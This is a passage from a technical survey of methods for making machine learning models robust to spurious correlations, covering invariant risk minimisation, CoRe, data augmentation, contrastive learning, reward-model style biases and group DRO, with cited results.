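### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, provide the definition behind this framework. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the style variable had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if, for all style values z and z′,

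f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)).

For Waterbirds, this means pasting the same bird onto a different scene never changes the prediction. The definition applies to each input separately. Ordinary data cannot confirm that a model satisfies it, because each bird appears on only one background.

The definition implies independence conditions that can be checked in data. If the class causes the input, an invariant prediction is independent of the style variable within each class. If the input causes the class and a common cause links class and style, the prediction is independent of the style variable overall. Veitch and colleagues turned both conditions into penalties based on the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance used for alignment. Their method compares style values within one domain, so it needs style labels or a proxy for them.

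They tested the penalties with BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they added a random marker to the words "the" and "a" and made it correlate with the review score. Reviewers write the text to explain their score, so the problem is anti-causal. Switching the marker changed 1.4% of predictions with the penalty applied within classes, compared with 2.8% at best with the overall penalty.

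A more natural test used the review's sentiment as the style variable. The task, also anti-causal, was to predict whether a product carried the tag "Clothing". The test edits swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, and the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to these edits than no penalty did. When the task was to predict helpfulness, which depends on the text, the overall penalty worked better.

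On MultiNLI, where crowd workers wrote sentences to fit a given label, the penalty within classes raised worst-group accuracy substantially and lowered average accuracy slightly. The overall penalty did not help. These comparisons are stronger evidence for the causal argument than the benchmark results, because the penalty was the main thing that changed. But a model can meet either condition without being counterfactually invariant, because counterfactual invariance is defined for single inputs, while the conditions apply to distributions.

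### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction, an older approach introduced by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen in 2016, looks directly for the causes of the outcome Y. It assumes that the mechanism by which the direct causes produce Y stays the same in every domain, while other parts of the system may change. For each subset of the measured variables, the method fits a regression and tests whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, have the same distribution in all domains. It reports only the variables found in every subset that passes.

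Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

A regression of Y on both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one domain and 20 in another, the weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training therefore relies mostly on X₂, which is nearly a copy of Y. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the predictions become useless. A regression on X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both domains, and changing X₂ doesn't affect its predictions.

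Invariant causal prediction would miss this solution, because the residuals of the regression on X₁ have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The number of subsets it has to test also doubles with each added variable, and the variables have to be meaningful causes and effects, which pixels are not. Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, adds that the principle depends on restrictive assumptions, such as the absence of unobserved common causes.

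### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn suitable features from raw inputs. A network computes features Φ(X), and a classifier w uses them. If R_e is the average loss in domain e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every training domain e.

Features that include the background fail this condition if the background predicts the class better in one domain than in another, because each domain then has a different best classifier. The condition allows the noise in Y to vary, so X₁ in the example above satisfies it.

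Solving this exactly is hard, because checking the condition means training a separate classifier for each domain every time the features change. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and lets the network output the prediction f(X) directly. It minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that domain. With squared loss, this means E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)·Y]. The weight λ sets how strongly training enforces the condition.

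### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and digits 5 to 9 the other. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the resulting label for 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images.

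A rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time in every domain, while a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on average in training but only 10% at test. More pooled data would not favour the digit rule, as in the calculation with noisy bird labels. Only comparing the domains shows that colour is the unstable cue.

| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
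| Ordinary training | 87% | 17% |
| IRM | 71% | 67% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73% | 73% |

In 2019 this was a striking result, because IRM nearly matched a model given no colour information, without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction, came close to the published scores after much tuning, but training was unstable. In the most common failure, λ was too large and the network gave the same output for every image, which satisfies the condition but leaves accuracy at 50%.

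Colored MNIST also differs from many real problems in that its content predicts the class only weakly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that ordinary training can rely on style even when content predicts the class perfectly. Success on Colored MNIST is weak evidence that a method prevents that kind of failure, which is closer to the one in Waterbirds.

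### How IRM fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which each domain has its own relation between style and class. When the input is a linear mixture of content and style and the features are also linear, IRM recovers the best content-only predictor if there are more domains than style dimensions, and otherwise relies on style. Data from five hospitals would suffice for at most four style dimensions, and photographs are likely to vary in many more. With too few domains, a predictor that uses only style can even have a lower training loss than the best content-only predictor.

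A nonlinear network can also satisfy the penalty almost perfectly while still relying on style in new domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses content on inputs resembling the training data and behaves like the ordinary solution almost everywhere else. The penalty is computed only on training inputs, so it stays close to zero. In a sufficiently different domain where the style correlation is reversed, accuracy falls almost to 0%. The result proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

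The practical penalty can also lead to the wrong solution in a very simple problem. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, the digit's class and the colour, each equal to +1 or −1. With 25% label noise, IRMv1 finds the digit rule. They then lowered the noise to 10% and made colour differ from the label 20% of the time in one domain and 25% in the other.

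The predictor that uses only the digit outputs 0.8 or −0.8. A second predictor, which also has zero penalty, outputs about ±0.96 when digit and colour agree and ±0.29 when they do not. The digit always determines the sign. The second predictor's training losses are 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the digit-only predictor, so the practical method prefers it. In a test domain where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the losses are as follows.

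| Predictor | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Digit only (exact IRM) | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM | 0.38 |

All three predict the same classes here, so practical IRM makes the confidence worse but leaves accuracy unchanged. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many domains of this kind would not help, because for a fixed predictor, the derivative in the penalty changes linearly with the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. If it is zero at two rates, it is zero at every rate, including the one in the test domain. The predictor therefore passes the scaling check in every domain, although the best output for each combination of digit and colour differs between domains.

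When there are too few domains, one option is to create more. Arjovsky and colleagues caution that random halves of a dataset are too similar to help, and that splitting by an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relation. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proposes reweighting a single dataset according to a candidate predictor's own outputs and penalising changes in the predictor's error across the reweighted versions. This recovers the causal predictor under the paper's assumptions, but those include a causal model with a consequence that can be observed in one dataset.

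### Choosing the graph

A more basic objection is that it may be impossible to tell from the data which graph is right. In the two-input version of Colored MNIST, the label could produce the digit with 25% noise, or the digit could produce the label with 25% noise. If both classes are equally common in every domain, the two graphs give identical data. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same point about their own model.

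The choice of what to hold constant matters when class frequencies change. Wang and Veitch generated the label first and varied its frequency across four training domains. The digit still agreed with the label 75% of the time within each class, but the probability of the label given the digit now varied across domains. When the digit indicated the positive class, the label was positive 25% of the time in a domain where 10% of labels were positive, and 96% of the time in a domain where 90% were. IRM holds this probability constant across domains, so it could not use the digit as intended. The predictor it learned would be right about 43% of the time in the balanced test domain, where colour is reversed.

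Weighting the examples so that class frequencies matched across domains solved the problem, and IRM reached the optimal 75%. Wang and Veitch then generated the digit first and the label from it. In that case plain IRM worked, but with the same weighting it learned a predictor that always outputs 0. Balancing classes is routine in machine learning, but here it amounts to a causal assumption.

The defence of the causal approach is that developers need to know only which of the three families applies, not the full graph. They can often tell from how the data was collected. A disease precedes its scan, for example, and MultiNLI's crowd workers received the label before they wrote the sentence. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* goes further with a method that needs no explicit causal structure, although it still assumes that labels generate the inputs.

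But a real shift may not fit any of the families. If one clinic sees more advanced disease than another, vessel damage is more common among its sick patients, so P(X⊥ | Y) differs between the clinics. Alignment within classes would then suppress useful information about the disease. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that it is an open question how often real shifts have the structure CISA assumes.

### Using unlabelled data in anti-causal problems

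Unlabelled data are more useful where developers can defend the anti-causal assumption, which is that the class causes the input. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) finds that unlabelled target data always help in this case, but do not help prediction when the input causes the class.

Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, use unlabelled data from many training domains to prepare for a domain they have not seen. They predict a number Y, and assume that each domain adds a disturbance to the inputs that is independent of Y:

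X = f₀(Y, U, noise) + ε_e.

In this model, U may affect both X and Y, but its distribution does not depend on the domain. Any difference in the average input between domains must then come from the disturbance, so unlabelled inputs are enough to reveal it. For a linear predictor with weights β, the method minimises

average squared error on labelled data + γ βᵀVβ,

where V is the covariance matrix of the domain averages. If a sensor's average reading varies greatly between domains, giving it a large weight is expensive. Unlike alignment of whole distributions with a learned network, this penalty acts on shifts that the model attributes to style by assumption.

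Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case error over a set of disturbances in the directions seen during training. The disturbances can be larger than any in the training domains, and γ sets how large. A related penalty uses changes in the inputs' covariances instead of changes in the inputs' averages.

One test of the first penalty used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp whose colours can be controlled separately. The task was to infer the brightness of one colour from six sensor readings while the brightness of another colour varied between domains. The method's error was lower than or similar to that of every alternative, and its advantage was largest when only three of the five training domains had labels.

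The second test was to predict stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, from blood pressure waveforms. Each of the 128 patients was a domain. Patients differ in their usual stroke volume, which violates the assumption that the domain does not affect Y, so Saengkyongam and colleagues subtracted each patient's average and predicted only the variation around it. With the covariance penalty, errors fell most for the patients whose stroke volume was hardest to predict. The median correlation between predicted and actual changes stayed near 0.8, similar to ordinary regression, so the method had not simply shrunk its predictions towards zero.

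Choosing γ remains a problem. On stroke volume, a version tuned with the test patients' labels did much better than one tuned without them. The experiments cover only linear predictors, on raw sensor readings or features from a fixed network, so they do not show that the method would find content in photographs.

### Combining stable and unstable features

Even perfectly stable features can leave out useful information. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) study how to outline organs, vessels and tumours in three-dimensional scans. In their causal graph, the label produces both stable and unstable features, and the domain affects only the unstable ones. They prove that, in every domain where the unstable features add information, the best predictor that uses both kinds of feature has a lower expected loss than the best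 one that uses only stable features.

A model trained elsewhere may not benefit, however, because the best predictor may differ between domains, and finding it can require labels from the new one. In the test domain of Colored MNIST, the best way to use colour is to reverse the association between colour and label found in the training domains. This gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from using the digit alone. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on the original association and scored 17%.

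Diaz and colleagues try to limit this risk with MaskGen, a method that gives a network both the raw scan and features that vary little between scanners, which come from a frozen model. During training, it hides random parts of this combined input so that the network cannot depend on the scan alone. They measured performance with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 100 for a perfect match.

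On validation data, stable features alone scored 41.3 for brain tumours, while the masked combination scored 47.2. For brain vessels, the scores were only slightly different, at 51.7 and 52.2. On test data from new domains, MaskGen had the best average rank of ten methods across six datasets. It scored 47.8 for brain vessels, compared with 24.6 for ordinary training. For heart scans of severe disease, it improved the score only from 63.6 to 65.8, and two other methods did slightly better.

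A model can also learn the new relation after deployment. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) separates stable from unstable features so that a model can start with a stable predictor and adapt quickly to a new domain. Diaz and colleagues included this method in their comparison and let it use unlabelled scans from the target domain. It beat MaskGen on brain vessels, 49.0 to 47.8, but scored lower on the other five datasets.

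## Training on pairs that share the same content

Two photographs of the same person can differ in lighting, pose and background, but they show the same face. A developer who knows they show the same person can train a classifier to give both the same output, without specifying which parts of the picture make up the face. Many datasets already contain information about which examples share content, such as patient numbers or which frames come from the same video. Developers can also create pairs by editing, for example by changing the brightness of a photograph or rewording a text.

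### Conditional variance regularisation

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, turned this idea into a penalty called CoRe, short for conditional variance regularisation. It requires a class label for every training image and an identifier, such as the name of the person shown, for some of them. It does not require domain labels or style labels. Images that share both a class and an identifier form a group, and every other image forms a group of its own. Let f(x) be the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, and let μ_j be the average score in group S_j. With m groups, the penalty is

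C = (1/m) Σ_j (1/|S_j|) Σ_{i∈S_j} (f(x_i) − μ_j)²,

and training minimises the average classification loss plus λC. A second version penalises the variance of the losses instead of the scores. The two versions performed about equally well in a comparison on one dataset.

Suppose the task is to detect glasses, and people with glasses mostly appear in heavily compressed photographs. A model gives 2 points for glasses and −2 for no glasses, then adds between −2 points for a sharp photograph and 2 for a heavily compressed one. The training data are two photographs of Anna wearing glasses, one heavily and one moderately compressed, and a sharp photograph of Ben without glasses. The scores are 4, 2 and −4. Anna's average is 3, so the variance in her group is 1. Ben's group has variance 0, so C = ½. A second model does not use compression and gives scores of 2, 2 and −2, so C = 0.

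The first model has an average logistic loss of 0.054 and the second 0.127, so ordinary training selects the first, which uses compression. Under CoRe, the first model's total loss is 0.054 + λ/2, so the second model has the lower total once λ exceeds about 0.15.

The penalty applies only within groups, so it does not discourage different scores for Anna and Ben. A standard penalty on large weights would shrink differences both within and between groups. The identifier is essential for the penalty to work. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treated all images of a class as one group, the penalty did not reduce errors after a shift.

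They tested CoRe on several tasks in which a style variable was associated with the class in training and the association then changed. The table gives error rates.

| Task and style variable | Repeat images | Ordinary training, before and after the change | CoRe, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none; image quality | 5,000 | 2%, 65% | 13%, 28% |
| Adult or child (stick figures); movement | 50 | 3%, 41% | 4%, 9% |
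| Man or woman; glasses | 500 | 2%, 39% | 6%, 24% |
| Elephant or horse; colour | 250 | 24%, 52% | 30%, 30% |

In the first task, the photographs of people with glasses were compressed, a change that is barely visible. CoRe cut the error after the shift by more than half, but raised the error without the shift by 11 points. The balance between gain and loss was much better on the stick figures, with only 50 pairs among 20,000 images.

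The pairs worked better when the two photographs differed only in compression. Each group in the first task contained different photographs of one person, which vary in many other ways. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen paired photographs with recompressed copies of themselves, the error after the shift fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the same copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference. All the copied photographs showed people with glasses, and the copies were compressed like the originals, so poor image quality still predicted glasses.

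In a simple case where style affects the image linearly and the classifier is a logistic regression, CoRe provably reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss over arbitrarily large changes in style, given enough data and an infinitely strong penalty. The worst-case loss of ordinary training is infinite in this case. The proof requires at least as many repeat images as style dimensions, and style must vary in every direction within the groups. Invariant risk minimisation has a similar requirement for domains, but repeat images are usually much easier to collect than data from another domain, such as a second hospital.

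### The augmentation theorem

Where no repeat images exist, data augmentation can supply them by transforming the inputs. Wang and Veitch worked out when this is enough to produce a counterfactually invariant predictor, one whose output would stay the same if only the style of the input changed. Write X(z) for the input with style value z. A transformation t is label-preserving if, for every X(z), there is some z′ with

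t(X(z)) = X(z′).

In other words, the transformation has the same effect as changing the style and nothing else. Suppose that all the available transformations are label-preserving and that together they produce every possible style value. Wang and Veitch prove that either of two training procedures then yields the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the original data:

- train on the original data and require the representation of X and t(X) to be identical for every transformation;
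- train on the augmented data in the ordinary way, provided that the style is "purely spurious", meaning that the class is independent of the input once we know the style and the part of the input that style does not affect.

In the first procedure, if the transformations reach every style value, a model that treats X and t(X) alike gives the same output for every version of an input, which is the definition of counterfactual invariance. Minimising the loss then selects the most accurate such model. The second procedure works by breaking the association between style and class. The extra condition excludes inputs with a part that depends on both class and style, because that part could still carry information about the class.

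The theorem holds for all three families of causal graph, whereas the right penalty on feature distributions depends on the graph. Wang and Veitch therefore call idealised augmentation the "gold standard".

Waterbirds comes close to the ideal because anyone with the cut-out birds could paste each one onto both a land scene and a water scene. A rule based on the background would then be right for exactly half the pictures, while a rule based on the bird would be right for all of them, apart from labelling errors. However, the cut-outs already separate the bird from the background, so they are a kind of content label.

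Without such labels, a transformation may alter the content. Wang and Veitch give the example of colour in bird classification, since a bird of a different colour may belong to a different species. Suppose that two equally common species differ only in their plumage, which is red in one and yellow in the other. A model that must give the same output after any change of colour cannot tell them apart, so its accuracy on them is 50%. Ignoring colour does help in separating elephants from horses, but Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen remark that even there, one could ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant.

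Transformations can also miss a style value. If every bird is pasted onto forests and lakes, the network might still process snow as if it were water, because no training example constrains how it treats a duck in a snowfield. Wang and Veitch note that deep networks sometimes memorise the transformations used in training and fail on others. They add that full coverage is impossible in general because nobody has a complete list of the style variables. Incomplete augmentation can still help. For example, varying the brightness of retinal photographs makes a model less sensitive to the lighting in a clinic. It also does no harm if the transformations preserve the label.

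### What contrastive learning recovers

CoRe and the augmentation theorem both assume that the data have class labels. Contrastive learning trains a representation from pairs alone. It moves the features of two edited versions of one image closer together and pushes the features of different images apart. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied what such a representation contains. In their model, an image and its edited version are

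x = F(c, s) and x̃ = F(c, s̃),

so the edit changes s but never c. With unlimited data, contrastive training approximately minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where g is the network and H is entropy, a measure of how widely its outputs are spread. The entropy term stops the network from giving every image the same features.

von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any smooth network minimising this objective computes an invertible function of c. The features therefore contain all the information in the shared block and nothing else, although they need not separate the individual variables in it. To see why, suppose that the features depended on some part of s. That part would sometimes change between the two versions, so the features would differ and the first term would be above zero. The entropy term, for its part, favours features spread evenly over the whole available range, and this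 requires the network to keep every dimension of c.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- the edits never change c, and every variable in s has some chance of changing;
- F is smooth and invertible, so the image reveals both c and s completely;
- all combinations of c and s can occur, which rules out data where the two always agree;
- the number of features equals the number of variables in c.

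Style (s) may depend on content (c). In simulations with five content variables and five style variables, the features explained between 98% and 100% of the variation in c, whether or not the variables were related. They also explained 80% of the variation in s when content influenced style, but only 7% when all the variables were independent. The 80% result is compatible with the theorem, because features that record only c can still predict whatever depends on c.

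Results on images were less clear-cut. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered objects from seven classes in varying positions, rotations and colours, trained on edited pairs, and tested which properties a simple model could predict from the features.

| Edit | Object class, accuracy | Background colour, share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 1% |
| Small crops | 14% | 100% |
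| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 2% |

With small crops alone, the features predicted the background colour perfectly and the object class no better than chance. Adding colour distortion raised class accuracy to 100%, so the crops still contained the evidence about the class. The network seems to have satisfied the objective with the simplest property that the two crops shared, whereas theory predicts that it should have kept both colour and class.

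Even where the theorem applies, c includes everything the edits do not change, which may include much of what is usually called style. If no edit changes the background, for example, the background is part of c. The class labels must then determine which parts of c matter, which is the original problem.

*CLEAR* (Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard, 2025) avoids the need for matched pairs by treating any two examples of the same class as a pair. It also removes class information from a separate set of style features, and reports better classification of unseen combinations of content and style. However, the method assumes that style would be unrelated to class in unbiased data, and a strong spurious correlation makes most pairs share style as well as content. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, about 90% of same-class pairs show both birds on the background that matches their class. Removing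 class information from the style features could even push the background into the content features.

### Reward models and edited answers

The same problem arises in training language models. A reward model assigns a score r to an answer, and developers use the scores to train a language model towards answers that people prefer. The training data are pairs of answers to one question, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. The usual Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in scores Δ into a probability,

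P(first answer preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)),

and training minimises −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. A difference of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The label does not record why an answer was better. Accuracy and relevance are the content, but length and formatting also correlate with preference.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. To measure how such features affect models, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, the language model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and they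 compared the two rewritten versions. The models' preferences conflicted with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases.

Conflict was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because people also liked the structured versions. A model that ignored structure would therefore agree with people less often. Whether structure counts as style depends on whether developers want to predict these judgements or to correct them.

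Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled as worse. The rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same.

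Such pairs teach a model to penalize a feature rather than ignore it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it examined, and warns that attempts to remove a preference for long answers can reverse it, so that short wrong answers score higher than correct ones. Edited pairs in which the longer answer always loses clearly carry this risk, although the warning is not specific to them.

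### Editing quality instead of style

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take the opposite approach with a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, without anyone having to list the style variables.

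A second kind of pair teaches the reward model what to ignore. Crome places two existing answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so differences in length or polish should not count. For a tie the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases as ties, but a paraphrase can change the content. Swapping the question avoids this because it leaves the answers unchanged. Adding any type of tie they tested worked better than training with the quality edits alone.

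The results below are RewardBench accuracies for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Training | Average | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. But these changes lowered accuracy by a relative 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so most of Crome's advantage was already present on unmodified answers.

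Part of the gain may come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that writes the edits, because its judgement of what makes an answer better supplies content labels. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B instead, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They emphasise that Crome still outperformed RRM.

### Finding the misleading traits first

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the traits that a particular reward model favours. It trains a language model to propose reasons why one answer scored higher than another. To test a reason, an editor adds the trait to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if adding the trait raises the score and removing it lowers the score. From the traits that pass, the method selects those that seem unrelated to quality, such as padding or needlessly formal wording.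 It then writes them into rejected answers and retrains the reward model on the resulting pairs.

Their experiments include a control model retrained on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The figures are accuracies on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficially attractive answers.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary extra pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
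| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary extra data accounted for 60% to 71% of each improvement. The edits added about 3 points for the first two models and less than half a point for the third, which started out strongest. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the edited pairs raised FsfairX's accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered that of the other two.

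One of the six potentially misleading traits that He and colleagues identified is the use of precise uncertainty ranges. In their example the added range has no basis, but in a weather forecast or a medical prognosis such a range could be the most useful part of the answer. As with the colour of birds, an edit that preserves the content for one question may change it for another.

A more cautious approach uses edits to identify unreliable training pairs without adding new ones. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies simple rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the preferred answer, then measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If the lead falls from 1.2 points to 0.7, the pair's weight in training drops from 1 to 0.5. If the preference reverses, the weight drops further, but never below 0.1. A bad edit can therefore reduce the influence of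 a useful pair, but it doesn't directly teach a false preference.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where superficial cues are a poor guide, the method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed them only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. They acknowledge that their rules sometimes remove useful information or leave the misleading cue in place.

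## Labelling the style variable or a small balanced set

Supporters of extra labels argue that developers should pay for them instead of relying on assumptions about causal graphs or edits that they cannot verify. An annotator can check whether a bird is standing in front of water just by looking, but an edit to a photograph or an answer can change the content without anyone noticing. The labels may even be free, because they often exist as metadata in the training set, though usually not when the model is in use, as Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causally-motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*.

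### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Once style labels divide the training set into groups, developers can train for the worst-off group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, replaces the average loss with the largest group loss:

minimise over θ: max_g E[ loss(θ; x, y) | group g ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. This also minimises the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups, since no mixture has a higher loss than its worst group.

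The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g. The weights start out equal, and each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a group at random, then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for the other three groups. With η = 0.1, ten updates per group raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 25% to 69%. That group's weight stops growing once its loss is no higher than the others'. The bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time of each pass through the data.

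Large networks undermine this procedure. A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group, so it already minimises the worst-group loss on the training set, however badly it does on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual (10,000 times more on Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

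| Dataset | Settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

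When a network cannot fit all its training data, the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the rarest group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5% of its worst group right. The penalty is therefore harmful on its own and useful only with group DRO. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help either method, and only early stopping worked.

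Small groups still generalise worse than large ones. With the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for waterbirds on land, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about eight times larger for a group of 56 images than for one of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

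### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler use of the same labels is to draw examples from every group equally often. In a comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, this reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Fixed weights don't adjust to how hard each group is, and on MultiNLI they seem to have overemphasised one rare group at the expense of the others. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For a neural network, such weights may not exist.

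Developers can also equalise the groups by discarding data. On Waterbirds, subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* found that subsampling still works about as well as the alternatives on three of four datasets. The fourth column below is CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the style variables record whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

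| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Ordinary training does much better here than in the earlier experiments, after a wide search over settings guided by group labels on the validation set. Subsampling takes 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

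Reweighting and subsampling both remove the correlation between background and bird, but under reweighting a large network can still rely on the background and memorise the 240 exceptions, which now appear far more often in training. After subsampling, the background points to the wrong class in 112 of the 224 images, so a network that relied on it would have to memorise half the training set. In a simulation with 1,200 irrelevant noise features, reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right moment, because the network later used the noise to memorise examples.

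*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another explanation, based on linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between the classes. The most extreme training points determine where such a classifier draws its boundary, and a large group tends to contain more of them. The paper proves that balancing the groups lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

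Subsampling discards too much data on MultiNLI. Only 7% of the training sentences contain one of the negation words, so equalising the six groups removes 96% of the data. Group DRO uses all the data and scores 9 points higher.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and subsampling need style labels for the whole training set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that a much smaller labelled set can be enough. Its method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps.

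1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without style labels.
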